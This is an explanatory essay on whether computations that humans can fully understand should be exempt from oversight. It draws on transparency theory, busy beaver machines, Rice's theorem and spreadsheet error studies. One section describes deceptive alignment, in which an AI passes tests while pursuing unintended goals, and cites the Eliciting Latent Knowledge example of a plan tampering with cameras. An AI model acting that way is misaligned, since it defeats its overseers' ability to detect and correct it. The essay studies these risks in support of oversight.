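# Full human understanding as a threshold for exempting computations from oversight

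## What the threshold claims and what "fully understand" can mean

The understanding threshold exempts a computation from oversight, wholly or in part, if a human could fully understand it. All other computations remain subject to oversight, which here means any duty to have someone other than a computation's maker or user check, monitor, document or approve it. An auditor who recalculates a sample of payslips exercises oversight, and so does a regulator who must approve a medical device before doctors may use it.

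The threshold would exempt a small firm's payroll formula from oversight but not a language model, two computations at opposite ends of the range. The formula pays the hourly rate for the first 40 hours of the week and one and a half times that rate for every hour above 40. Someone who works 45 hours at $20 an hour earns 40 × 20 plus 5 × 30, or $950, which most adults could check with a pencil. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, also turns an input into an output by arithmetic, but it uses billions of numbers that no person chose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of neural networks, states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

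One reason to exempt fully understood computations is that scrutiny takes money and expert time, and an inspector checking a wage formula has less time for a language model. Another is that people check things because they may be surprised by them, and what a person fully understands should not surprise them. As the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano observed in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), people often write code and trust it to some extent without extensive testing, because they have a reason to think it will work; modest testing then catches slips in the code or the reasoning. This supports less testing but does not yet justify none, although some laws already exempt software that is simple or open to review.

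### The weak claim and the strong claim

The threshold rests on the claim that fully understanding a system is enough to release it from oversight. This is stronger than the claim that understanding a system helps to make it safe.

Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), states the weak claim twice. Its *Understandability principle* holds that the better people understand what goes on inside their AI, the more likely they are to succeed at aligning it. The page concedes that a principle this broad may verge on an "applause light", a phrase that everyone approves of but that settles little. The *Effability principle*, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is narrower and concerns insight into the deep structure of the AI's thinking. Its example is expected utility, the idea that an agent's choices come from a utility function (what it wants) and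 a probability distribution (what it expects to happen). A designer who has this idea can aim for a chess program that keeps a fixed preference for winning and improves only its beliefs about good moves. Without it, the designer may suppose that every goal has to remain open to change for the AI to cope with a changing world.

Both principles concern incremental improvements, such as somewhat more insight or somewhat better odds, and neither specifies a point at which checking may stop. Arbital describes a hypothetical developer who has no idea where the AI keeps its preferences but succeeds through heavy monitoring, tripwires and very modest ambitions. The page advises against trying this, but the example implies that oversight can sometimes make up for missing understanding. The strong claim is the converse, that understanding can make up for missing oversight. That claim needs its own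 argument, as well as a definition of "fully understand", which has several possible meanings.

### Three kinds of transparency

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) divides knowledge of a computation into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowing the algorithm, the rule that maps inputs to outputs. For the payroll formula, this means knowing the overtime rule. Structural transparency is knowing how the written code carries out that algorithm, such as whether the payroll program rounds after every line of the payslip or only at the end, and what the programming language's built-in rounding function does with half a cent. Creel gives a similar example from Python, whose ready-made integration functions accept several types of data and may not treat them as the programmer expects, but still return a number. Run transparency is knowing what happened in one actual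 run, with its real data and hardware, such as last Friday's payroll run, when somebody typed 450 hours instead of 45.

Having one kind of understanding does not guarantee having the others. Climate models accumulate "kludges", local fixes that make the program work but have no principled basis, until the description of the algorithm may no longer match what the program does. With a small neural network, a person could trace the response of every unit to an image and still not know why the network sorts images as it does. When cosmic rays flip bits aboard a balloon-borne telescope, the corrupted data are hard to explain from the algorithm or the code because the fault is in neither.

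If full understanding includes run transparency, the payroll formula qualifies only one payday at a time, after the payroll has run. If it covers only the algorithm and the code, the formula can be exempted, but someone still has to check the timesheets. One of Creel's main reasons for wanting transparency is that it helps people find artifacts, meaning results that the designers did not expect or want. On that view, understanding helps people check a computation but does not replace the checking.

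### Working out the answer by hand

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) suggested a stricter and more practical definition for machine learning. For a model to be fully understood, a person should be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. He called this simulatability. The payroll formula meets this standard, since a person can work through it in under a minute. A large language model does not, because it requires too many calculations to step through in reasonable time, however many people share the work.

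The definition is less helpful for cases between these two. Lipton noted that simulatability may refer to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one answer, and a large model can take little work per answer. Suppose the firm grows into a group with 10,000 pay grades, each with its own allowances. One employee's wage still takes six or seven steps to calculate, but no one can hold the whole scheme in mind. Lipton also granted that "reasonable" time is subjective, and concluded, against common practice, that linear models, lists of rules and decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) are not interpretable by nature. An unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A threshold that exempted programs by type, including every rule list but no neural network, would therefore exempt some programs that are harder to understand than others it held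 back.

Creel adds an objection that is harder to repair. Stepping through one calculation shows only one path through the program, and the easiest path might end immediately in an error message. Nobody would call a program transparent because they could follow that path. Requiring a person to follow every path does not help much, because there are infinitely many possible inputs. The person could be sure of having covered them all only by knowing how the parts of the code fit together, which is structural transparency. Creel also rejects the claim that a person could follow the steps "in principle", because for some long programs that would take more than a lifetime.

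*One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a post for alignment researchers, argues that a simulatable system can be no better than a human at its task, since a human could match it by going through the same steps. The post therefore proposes a looser test, which an algorithm passes if a person who has studied it for a few hours could carry it out with a pen and a blank sheet of paper, given enough time. Monte Carlo tree search, which game programs use to explore possible moves, passes this test, and a large neural network does not. One reader disputed the claim that simulatable systems can't outperform humans, because a training procedure might find a very simple rule that no human had thought of, which would be superhuman and easy to simulate. Another objected to the test, saying that he could not reproduce a large decision tree from memory either. The author agreed about large trees and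 asked readers not to take the definition too seriously.

### Knowing what the computation knows

Creel and Lipton are concerned with what a person knows about how a computation works. Christiano, in posts on informed oversight and universality, wants the overseer to know everything the computation knows. He considers a setting where a person or system rewards an AI for its actions. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why rewarding an AI well is difficult even for an overseer who is smarter than the AI. The reward steers the AI well only if the overseer judges the action at least as accurately as the AI can, and being smarter in general does not guarantee that in a particular case.

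"Knows" is an odd word for a program, and Christiano gives it a working sense. If a chess program makes a certain move, and one assumes that it is trying to win, one can ascribe to it the belief that the move leads to a good position. He admits any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs, as long as the ascription is not itself doing the hard work. The overseer's beliefs then have to dominate the beliefs ascribed to the computation, in this sense:

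E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

Here E is the expectation of the person judging the arrangement, E₁ is the overseer's, and E₂ is the one ascribed to the computation. X is any bounded quantity, and Φ is any simple fact about the beliefs of the overseer and the computation. The equation means that whichever such fact the judge learns, her best guess at X is the answer she expects from the overseer. If she learns that the overseer puts the likely damage from some plan at 10 and the computation's beliefs imply 50, her best guess is still 10.

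A payroll clerk easily meets this standard. She has the rule and the timesheet, so she learns nothing from the formula except the result of the arithmetic. A language model is trained on more text than anyone could read, and some of the patterns it has picked up may bear on whether its answer is good. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the danger with a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show. If a plan tampers with the cameras, the picture can look fine to the people watching the screen, even though the model in some sense contains the information that the cameras were tampered with.

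This definition is weaker than simulatability in one respect, since the overseer need not retrace the steps, but stronger in another. Christiano describes a forecasting procedure that fills in a large table of numbers under certain constraints and reads off a single entry. The steps are explicit, but they don't explain why the forecasts come out right or what the other entries imply about the world. Explaining this in a way a person could follow may take an argument much longer than the procedure itself. Someone could thus simulate a computation and still lack some of the knowledge it contains. Christiano presented the definition as preliminary and framed it as a requirement on the overseer, and it does not justify doing without one.

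### Who has to understand, and whether anyone does

The phrase "a human could fully understand" doesn't specify which human. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that writers use "opacity" to mean either a property of the system or the situation of the person facing it. In the second sense, the same payroll program is transparent to its programmer and opaque to the employee who thinks her overtime is wrong. Creel considers only skilled and knowledgeable makers and users, and sets aside the opacity that arises when a company conceals its code. That restriction is a poor fit for a rule about oversight, which exists largely for the sake of people outside the organization that built the system. Christiano's definition also depends on who is judging, because dominance always holds from somebody's point of view. He accepts that Google's engineers might conclude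 that their AI serves its users reasonably well, and that a user with different beliefs might disagree.

A threshold that exempts any computation humans "could" fully understand would include some that nobody currently understands. For example, it would exempt an understandable wage formula even if the only employee who understood it had written it in 2015 and then left the firm. Changing "could" to "does" would fix this, but the exemption would then lapse whenever the person who understands the computation changed jobs. The gap between what people could understand and what they do understand may also widen. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano remarked that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well, and that this work is itself likely to be automated. He agreed with a listener that the chances of understanding a system are better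 when there are fewer systems and more human labour goes into each.

### Ordinary error and unintended goals

Oversight guards against two risks. The first is ordinary error, such as a slip in the code, bad data, or a sound rule applied in the wrong place. The second arises only with capable systems, which may pursue a goal their makers did not intend and may behave well in tests because doing so serves that goal. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Barez and colleagues judge that the standard safety measures, which work on behaviour, are not robust to it. These measures include red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into misbehaving.

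Understanding a computation only sometimes protects against ordinary error. Cosmologists had long relied on two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, whose code experts could read. Creel reports that coding errors in them came to light when scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through both and compared the results. Lipton recounts a medical case in which even perfect code would not have helped. A model of the risk of dying from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than others. These patients did die less often in the data, because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, they would have lost the treatment that kept them alive. The rule "asthma lowers the risk" is as easy to read as any line of a wage formula, but someone reading the model could not learn from it that the lower risk depended on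 how hospitals treated these patients.

The case for the threshold is much better against unintended goals. A goal that steers behaviour must exist somewhere in the computation. Arbital argues that an advanced AI will probably end up with something like a utility function in a place its designers do not know, even if they don't write one in. Someone who knew every part of the computation, what each part is for and how the parts interact would find any such goal. If the payroll program contained an instruction to behave until 2030 and then divert a cent from every wage, a reader with structural transparency would find that instruction, while tests run in 2026 would not reveal it. No amount of behavioural testing can offer this, and it is the best reason to take the threshold seriously.

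But the argument depends on the word "fully". *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* discusses a method that trains a neural network so that a small decision tree can imitate it. A reader asked what happens if the tree and the network agree in 85 to 90 percent of cases and the failure occurs in the rest. The author had no ready answer, and those remaining cases are where a hidden goal would affect the network's behavior.

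The payroll formula would have no goal of its own even if nobody had ever read it, because it is too small to pursue anything. Its safety in this respect may therefore come from its lack of capability rather than from anyone understanding it, and its small size may also be why people can understand it. Telling the two explanations apart requires a computation that is capable and that a person still fully understands. Proposals to build AI from readable code are meant to produce one.

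### Four tests for a workable threshold

A regulator would need more than a sound argument to use the threshold. Four requirements seem fair. Officials must be able to apply the threshold before a computation goes into use, and different assessors must reach the same verdict. The computations it exempts must carry lower risk than those it does not. Finally, nobody should be able to meet it formally without the understanding it requires.

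Deciding in advance rules out any definition that includes run transparency. It also causes trouble for definitions that rest on predicting behaviour because, as Creel notes, the only way to learn the output of some programs is to complete the computation. An advance decision also applies only to the version that the official saw. If the firm changes its overtime rule in June, a decision made in January doesn't cover the new version.

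Published work gives little reason to expect assessors to agree on what a human can fully understand. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) found no set protocol for measuring simulatability. Its survey counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about what a formula would output, while an earlier study had measured how far people's estimates were from the true value. The two methods could rank the same formulas differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept, and its version of simulatability depends on what a human can "reasonably" inspect. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers who study the mechanisms of neural networks share no formal definition of what a description of a mechanism is. Two inspectors would agree about the firm's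 wage formula, but they might well disagree about the group with 10,000 pay grades.

Whether exempt computations carry less risk depends on facts other than how well people understand them, such as how many people they affect and how those people respond. FICO builds its credit scores with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and cites interpretability as a reason. Lipton observes that borrowers can raise their scores by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, without becoming any more able to repay. The scores are easy to game partly because many people understand how they work.

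The requirement that paperwork alone should not suffice may be the hardest to satisfy. A maker can easily declare that a competent person could understand the program, and attach the source code as proof. Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, warn against assuming that people who can see a system also know how it works and can govern it. Barez and colleagues count false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability research, so even an honest declaration may be wrong. A more convincing test would give the payroll program to someone who did not write it, along with ten timesheets that a third person picked, and ask for the wages and the reasons for them. That test is itself a form of oversight, because someone other than the maker or user does the checking. A threshold that demands real evidence of understanding can therefore exempt a computation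 only from scrutiny that would have followed the test.

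## Short programs that people can read but not predict

Short programs can be hard to predict. Anyone who has read the payroll formula can say what it will do with any timesheet, but for some equally short programs, nobody can say whether they will ever stop, even after reading every instruction. With others, people were sure they knew what the program would do and were wrong for years. Both cases matter for the understanding threshold because the reason for oversight is what a program will do, and an official who decides in advance can read only its text.

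### Ten table entries and 47 million steps

Turing machines, which Alan Turing described in 1936, are among the simplest programs there are. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a few states, which go by letters. At each step, the state and the symbol under the head pick out one entry in a table, and that entry fixes which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. Five states and two symbols make ten entries:

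| State | Head over a 0 | Head over a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, right, B | write 1, left, C |
| B | write 1, right, C | write 1, right, B |
| C | write 1, right, D | write 0, left, E |
| D | write 1, left, A | write 1, left, D |
| E | stop | write 0, left, A |

This machine starts in state A on a tape of zeros. It writes four 1s in its first four steps and erases two of them in the next three. A patient child could work out the next steps on squared paper. The machine stops when it reads a 0 in state E, which happens after 47,176,870 steps.

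In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how many steps a machine with a given number of states can run before it stops, ignoring machines that never stop. He devised this question, known as the busy beaver question, to give a simple example of something that no program can compute for every size of machine. The answers for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. Radó thought the four-state case "entirely hopeless" in 1963, but Allen Brady published a proof of the answer twenty years later. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine in the table in 1989. Brady then predicted that nobody would ever prove that it runs the longest of the five-state machines that stop, but an online collaboration completed the proof in 2024, as *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes.

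Running the winner is easy on a modern computer, but ruling out all the other five-state machines was hard. There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in the table, which the collaboration cut to 181,385,789 by leaving out duplicates and entries that a machine never reaches. It then had to show, for each machine, either that it stops by step 47,176,870 or that it never stops. Waiting cannot show that a machine never stops. One machine, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ chaotic steps, which would take over 10³⁵ years at a billion steps a second.

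The collaboration therefore wrote "deciders", programs that each settle a large family of machines. Nearly all of them look for a set of configurations (a configuration is the state, the position of the head and the contents of the tape) that includes every configuration the machine visits. If no step leads out of the set and the machine doesn't stop at any configuration in it, the machine runs forever. Thirteen machines that no decider could settle needed individual proofs, one of which is almost 7,000 lines long. The complete argument takes nearly 38,000 lines in Coq, a proof assistant (software that checks each step of a formal proof). In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to translate most of it for another proof assistant, Lean. The translation was complete by 25 July, according to the July edition of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly digest of this research.

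These totals overstate how hard a typical ten-entry program is, since the deciders settled all but 13 in bulk. But all the tables are the same size, so a rule that exempted programs for being short would exempt those 13 too.

### Antihydra

With six states, the table has twelve entries, and no one has yet determined whether one machine of this size, Antihydra, ever halts. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, a contributor called mxdys reported in June 2024 that the machine seemed to behave randomly, and another, Racheline, soon worked out the rule behind it. Until then, readers had the whole table but did not know what algorithm it carried out.

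The machine starts with n = 8 and repeatedly replaces n with 3n/2, rounded down. It halts if there have ever been more than twice as many odd values as even ones. To track this, a counter goes up by 2 for each even value and down by 1 for each odd value, and the machine halts if the counter reaches −1.

| Value of n | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | even | even | even | odd | even | even | even | odd |
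| Counter | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 |

The fifth value, for instance, is 3 × 27 / 2 = 40.5, rounded down to 40. After eight values the counter is at 10, well above −1.

Suppose that even and odd values turned up like heads and tails. The counter would then gain half a point per turn on average. Let P(c) be the chance that a counter now at c ever falls to −1. The next turn takes it to c + 2 or to c − 1 with equal chance, so

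P(c) = ½ P(c + 2) + ½ P(c − 1).

The solution that equals 1 at c = −1 and approaches 0 as c grows is P(c) = ((√5 − 1)/2)^(c+1), or roughly 0.618^(c+1). At c = 10 that is about 1 in 200. Researchers have simulated 2³⁸ turns (about 275 billion), by which point the counter is above 137 billion. For a counter that high, the formula gives a chance of halting that starts with more than 28 billion zeros after the decimal point.

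Almost no one who works on the problem expects Antihydra to halt, but this is not a proof, because each value determines the next and nobody has shown that the pattern of odd and even values will resemble coin tosses forever. Blanchard and colleagues call such conclusions "probviously" true, a blend of "probabilistic" and "obvious". They warn that a bad probabilistic model can give a 100 percent chance of halting to a machine proven never to halt.

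Antihydra's rule resembles the one in the Collatz problem, a long-standing problem that asks where a sequence ends up if each even number n is replaced by n/2 and each odd n by (3n + 1)/2. BusyBeaverWiki's *Collatz-like* describes problems of this type as "famously difficult". No general method can settle all of them, because rules of this kind can encode any computation. Brubaker, in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra*, reports that researchers do not expect to find the six-state value soon, because they would first have to understand Antihydra.

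AI has recently solved many open problems and is making progress on this family too. The September edition of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes a clear rise in solved six-state machines largely to AI solvers. The list of undecided machines shrank from 1,064 in late July to 797 on 30 September. Antihydra remains undecided, however, and on 21 November BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still described the six-state value as unsolved.

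Antihydra has all the transparency that Creel asks for. People know its algorithm, BusyBeaverWiki has a configuration-by-configuration proof of how the twelve table entries carry it out, and anyone can record every step a run has taken so far. A reader could also pass the pen-and-paper test from *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* after a minute's study. But none of this lets the reader predict how a run will continue. Lipton's simulatability does exclude Antihydra, because it requires a person to finish the calculation in reasonable time. But to apply that test in advance, an official would need to know whether the calculation ends, which is still an open question.

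### Rice's theorem

A proof about Antihydra may come any month, but it would settle the question for only one program. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to programs in general. It states that for any non-trivial property of behaviour, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it. A program's behaviour here means the output it gives for each input and the inputs on which it never finishes. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, such as "never returns a negative wage".

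The proof builds on Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own text, then loops forever if the answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "runs forever", so the algorithm would be wrong about that program.

Now suppose somebody had a checker for some property of behaviour. Suppose also that a program that never finishes on any input lacks the property, and that another program, G, has it. (If the program that never finishes has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) To find out whether any program M halts, we could write a new program that runs M and then does whatever G would do with its input. If M halts, the new program behaves exactly like G and so has the property. If M runs forever, the new program never finishes and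 so lacks it. Running the checker on the new program would therefore show whether M halts. No algorithm can do that for every M, so no such checker exists.

An inspector who follows a fixed manual is also carrying out an algorithm, so no manual can sort every program correctly by what it does. The theorem rules out only a single method for all programs. People can still settle particular ones, as the busy beaver collaboration did 181 million times. A method may also leave some programs undecided. The deciders could return "unknown", and an inspectorate could likewise exempt only the programs on which it reaches a firm verdict and keep the others under oversight. The theorem also does not apply to properties of a program's text. A checker can easily confirm that a program has no loops and no procedures that call themselves, and such a program always finishes if each of its basic operations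 does.

In principle, programs with bounded memory also escape the theorem, and every real computer has bounded memory. If the tape of a five-state machine is limited to 20 cells, the machine has 5 × 20 × 2²⁰ possible configurations, or about 105 million. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a configuration, and because each configuration determines the next, it will loop forever. A laptop could quickly check whether the machine halts or loops. With 300 cells, however, the number of configurations has 94 digits and far exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, so an official with a deadline gains little from knowing that the memory is bounded.

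Predicting whether a particular program halts can also be as hard as answering a hard question in mathematics. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, that is, if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. Another machine, with 748 states, halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, that machine runs forever, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that nobody can prove this from those axioms.

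### The midpoint of a binary search

Antihydra does no useful work, so nobody will ask a regulator to exempt it, and most programs people use are not like it. But a reader can be wrong in a more ordinary way about binary search, one of the most familiar procedures in computing.

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list, much as a person finds a name in a telephone directory. It looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the target and repeats the process on the rest. A list of a billion entries takes about 30 looks. If "low" and "high" mark the ends of the part still in play, the program finds the middle with the line

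mid = (low + high) / 2

Jon Bentley printed a version of this in his textbook *Programming Pearls*, with an argument that the program was correct. Joshua Bloch used the same line when he wrote the search routine for Java's standard library, where it stayed for about nine years. In 2006, after the fault had broken somebody's program, he explained on Google's research blog that the line was wrong.

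Java stores an ordinary whole number in 32 bits, so the largest value it can hold is 2,147,483,647. A sum above that limit wraps round to a negative number that is too small by 2³², or 4,294,967,296. In a very long list, low might be 1,500,000,000 and high 2,000,000,000. The sum should be 3,500,000,000, but Java computes 3,500,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −794,967,296. The program halves this to get −397,483,648, looks for an entry at that position, and crashes because lists have no negative positions. Writing the line as low + (high − low) / 2 fixes the bug, because 1,500,000,000 + 250,000,000 gives the correct midpoint, 1,750,000,000, without exceeding the limit.

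The error could arise only in lists of more than about a billion entries, so tests on shorter lists would all have passed. Ordinary computers could not hold lists that long when Bentley's book came out in 1986, but the same code became dangerous as the data grew.

Readers of this line had functional transparency, since they knew the algorithm thoroughly. They lacked structural transparency, because they read the plus sign as ordinary addition rather than as the operation Java performs on 32-bit numbers. Unlike Antihydra, the line involved no open problem. The limit was in Java's public documentation, and any programmer who thought of it could have found the fault in a minute. But a programmer who didn't think of it would not have noticed anything missing, and would honestly have declared the routine fully understood. The ten-timesheet test, which would catch a false claim about the payroll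 program, would not have helped much here. Given ten lists to search by hand, the programmer would have predicted every result correctly, unless whoever chose the lists had thought to include one with more than a billion entries.

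## Spreadsheets

Spreadsheets ought to be the easiest case for the understanding threshold. A spreadsheet is a grid of cells, and each cell holds a number, some text or a formula that calculates a value from other cells. Anyone who clicks on a cell can read its formula. With the hours in cell B2 and the hourly rate in C2, the payroll rule looks like this:

=MIN(B2,40)*C2 + MAX(B2-40,0)*C2*1.5

Many business spreadsheets contain little that is harder than this, and some laws exempt spreadsheets from their rules on automated systems. Bloch's search routine failed only on lists of more than a billion entries, but spreadsheet formulas give wrong results on everyday figures. Researchers have been counting these errors since the 1980s.

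### How often formulas are wrong

Many of these counts come from laboratories, where the experimenter knows the right answer and can find every error. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, combined 14 such studies, in which 967 people working alone built spreadsheets for various tasks. On average, 3.9 percent of their cells contained an error. Before testing, professional programmers make errors at a similar rate, in 1.9 to 3.7 percent of their lines of code.

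Spreadsheet errors are common even when the problem is simple. In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko (1996) asked 72 business students to work out a bid for building a wall, a task he had designed to be simple and to need no special knowledge. Even so, 38 percent of their models contained an error. In a later study with a wall-building task, the instructions mentioned crews of two working three eight-hour days, which makes 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours of labour per wall. Some participants forgot the size of the crew and got 24. More than half of the errors in that study were omissions of this kind, which are hard to spot because a reader who checks the formula 3 × 8 finds a correct multiplication and nothing to show that a number is missing.

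Experience helped little. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reported no significant difference between undergraduates, business students new to spreadsheets and business students with at least 250 hours of practice. People were also overconfident about their own work. In one experiment, the median participant estimated a 10 percent chance of having made an error, but 86 percent of participants had made one.

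Auditors find much the same in spreadsheets that organizations use. In 85 detailed inspections, most of them by commercial firms and typically lasting several days each, 94 percent of the spreadsheets had errors. In 2000, Panko reported errors in only 24 percent of 367 spreadsheets, but 273 of the 367 came from a tax audit that reported only errors large enough to require extra payments. The few audits that reported error rates by cell found errors in 0.4 to 2.5 percent of cells. Those rates are lower than most laboratory results, although auditors can count only the errors they notice.

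Some specialists distrust the laboratory figures. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* questions their relevance to real workplaces and notes that nobody has observed developers at work closely enough to see them make mistakes. The audit figures may also be biased, because companies may pay for audits mainly when a spreadsheet worries them. But even the lowest rate, 0.4 percent, matters in a workbook with hundreds of formulas.

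### What inspectors miss

Error rates in spreadsheets matter more because people can't reliably find the errors by reading formulas. *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) reports an experiment in which 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Panko had them work alone first and took steps to keep them from rushing. On average they caught 63 percent of the errors. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in 20 groups of three, which raised the figure to 83 percent. The groups found no new errors and only pooled what their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had caught.

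If each student had missed errors at random, three of them together would have caught 1 − 0.37³, or about 95 percent. The groups caught far fewer because students tended to miss the same errors. In an experiment by Anderson with 14 planted errors, fewer than one in ten experienced developers found the three hardest, fewer than six in ten found even the simplest, and nobody found all 14. Panko puts the average detection rate across nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, at 60 percent.

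Professional training makes little difference. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes a study by Galletta and colleagues in which inspectors found 56 percent of the errors. Accountants did slightly better than business students, and experienced spreadsheet users did no better than beginners. Panko also found no evidence that checking whether the results look plausible catches even the most serious errors, although colleagues often check each other's spreadsheets that way.

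*Spreadsheet quality assurance* (Poon, Lau and colleagues, 2023), the most recent broad review of this research, covers 122 papers published up to June 2022. It repeats the 94 percent figure and finds that researchers have paid more attention to detecting and removing faults than to specification and design. One of its examples shows why specification matters. A company pays salespeople 5 percent commission on sales of $1,500 or more and 3 percent on anything less, but the formula tests whether sales are greater than 1,500. Someone who sells exactly $1,500 then gets $45 instead of $75. A reader who understands that formula completely still can't tell it is wrong without knowing the company's policy.

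### The chance of at least one error

Small error rates add up quickly over a whole spreadsheet. Let p be the chance that any one formula is wrong. The chance that it is right is 1 − p, and if errors strike independently, the chance that all n formulas are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

as *Correctness is not enough* (2008) sets out, counting a formula and its exact copies as one. With 100 formulas and an error rate of 1 percent, this comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. An inspector who catches 60 percent of the errors leaves 0.4 percent of the formulas wrong, and 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ is still about 33 percent.

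| Inspection of 100 formulas | Formulas still wrong | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 63% |
| Catches 60% of errors | 0.4% | 33% |
| Catches 83% of errors | 0.17% | 16% |
| Catches 99% of errors | 0.01% | 1% |

The 83 percent row applies to a team that finds errors as well as Panko's groups of three. No inspection method in his surveys finds close to 99 percent of errors. At his average laboratory error rate of 3.9 percent per formula, an uninspected spreadsheet with 100 formulas has a 98 percent chance of containing an error.

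Real errors may cluster, because someone who misunderstands a rule will get it wrong in several places. For a given average error rate, clustering lowers the chance that a spreadsheet contains at least one error, so the calculation gives only a rough estimate. Some errors also don't matter. But the calculation shows why it isn't enough to apply a threshold to each formula separately. A person may understand every formula, with only a small risk of a slip in each, and still be more likely than not to have an error somewhere in the spreadsheet.

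### Reinhart and Rogoff's missing countries

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt", a paper that compared economic growth at different levels of public debt. They took data from 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009 and sorted each country's years into four groups by the ratio of its debt to its annual output. Growth averaged 4.1, 2.8 and 2.8 percent in the three groups with debt below 90 percent of output, and −0.1 percent in the group above it. Politicians who wanted to cut public spending, including the American congressman Paul Ryan and the British chancellor George Osborne, cited the work.

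Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, could not reproduce these figures from the data on the economists' website, which did not show exactly which years and methods the original paper had used. They asked for the working spreadsheet and received it on 4 April 2013. Its averaging formula left out the rows for Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Herndon and colleagues posted their critique on 15 April, and put average growth at 2.2 percent when debt was above the 90 percent line.

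The five missing countries account for only a small part of that difference. Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) calculated in *Errata* that restoring them raised the average by 0.3 percentage points. Most of the rest came from the choice of years and the method of averaging, as New Zealand shows. The original calculation omitted the country's high-debt years from 1946 to 1949, when growth was 7.7, 11.9, −9.9 and 10.8 percent, and used only 1951, when it was −7.6 percent. With all five years, New Zealand's average is 2.6 percent. Pollin explained in LSE's *Public debt, GDP growth and austerity* that because the method gave each country equal weight, New Zealand's one year counted as much as 19 years in another country. When Reinhart and Rogoff corrected the New Zealand data, the overall average rose to 1.0 or 2.0 percent, depending on which historical growth figures they used.

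The missing rows were a failure of structural transparency. The economists knew they wanted an average over all 20 countries, but the formula in the cell omitted some of them. Outside readers also lacked functional transparency, because the published material did not describe the full procedure.

### A sum in place of an average at JPMorgan

In early 2012 the investment office of the American bank JPMorgan adopted a new model of value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. The model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied and pasted data between them. One step was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) recounts that the formula divided by their sum instead.

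Suppose a rate rises from 4 to 6. The change, 2, should be divided by the average, 5, to give 40 percent. The spreadsheet divided it by the sum, 10, which gives 20 percent. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so every movement came out at half its proper size. The portfolio's trades, known as the "London Whale" after a trader's nickname, lost about $6 billion that year. The formula did not cause those trades, but it understated their risk while the bank was deciding how much to take. The bank's own inquiry also found that it had approved the model under pressure and given it too few resources.

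Structural transparency failed here too, because the modeller intended an average but wrote a sum. A movement of 20 percent looks as plausible as one of 40, so a glance at the results would not have revealed the error. The ten-timesheet test would have worked well, because recalculating even one case by hand would have exposed it.

### England's lost COVID-19 cases

On 4 October 2020 Public Health England, then the national public health agency, announced that its daily figures had left out 15,841 positive COVID-19 tests from about the previous eight days. Laboratories had sent their results as plain text files, which can be of any length. The agency loaded these files into templates in an old Excel format limited to 65,536 rows. Each case took several rows, so a template could hold only about 1,400 cases. When infections rose in September, some files exceeded the limit, and the rows that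 did not fit were missing from the data the agency passed on.

The people tested still got their results, but the contact tracers received the missing cases too late to warn everyone these people might have infected. The agency solved the immediate problem by splitting the files into smaller batches.

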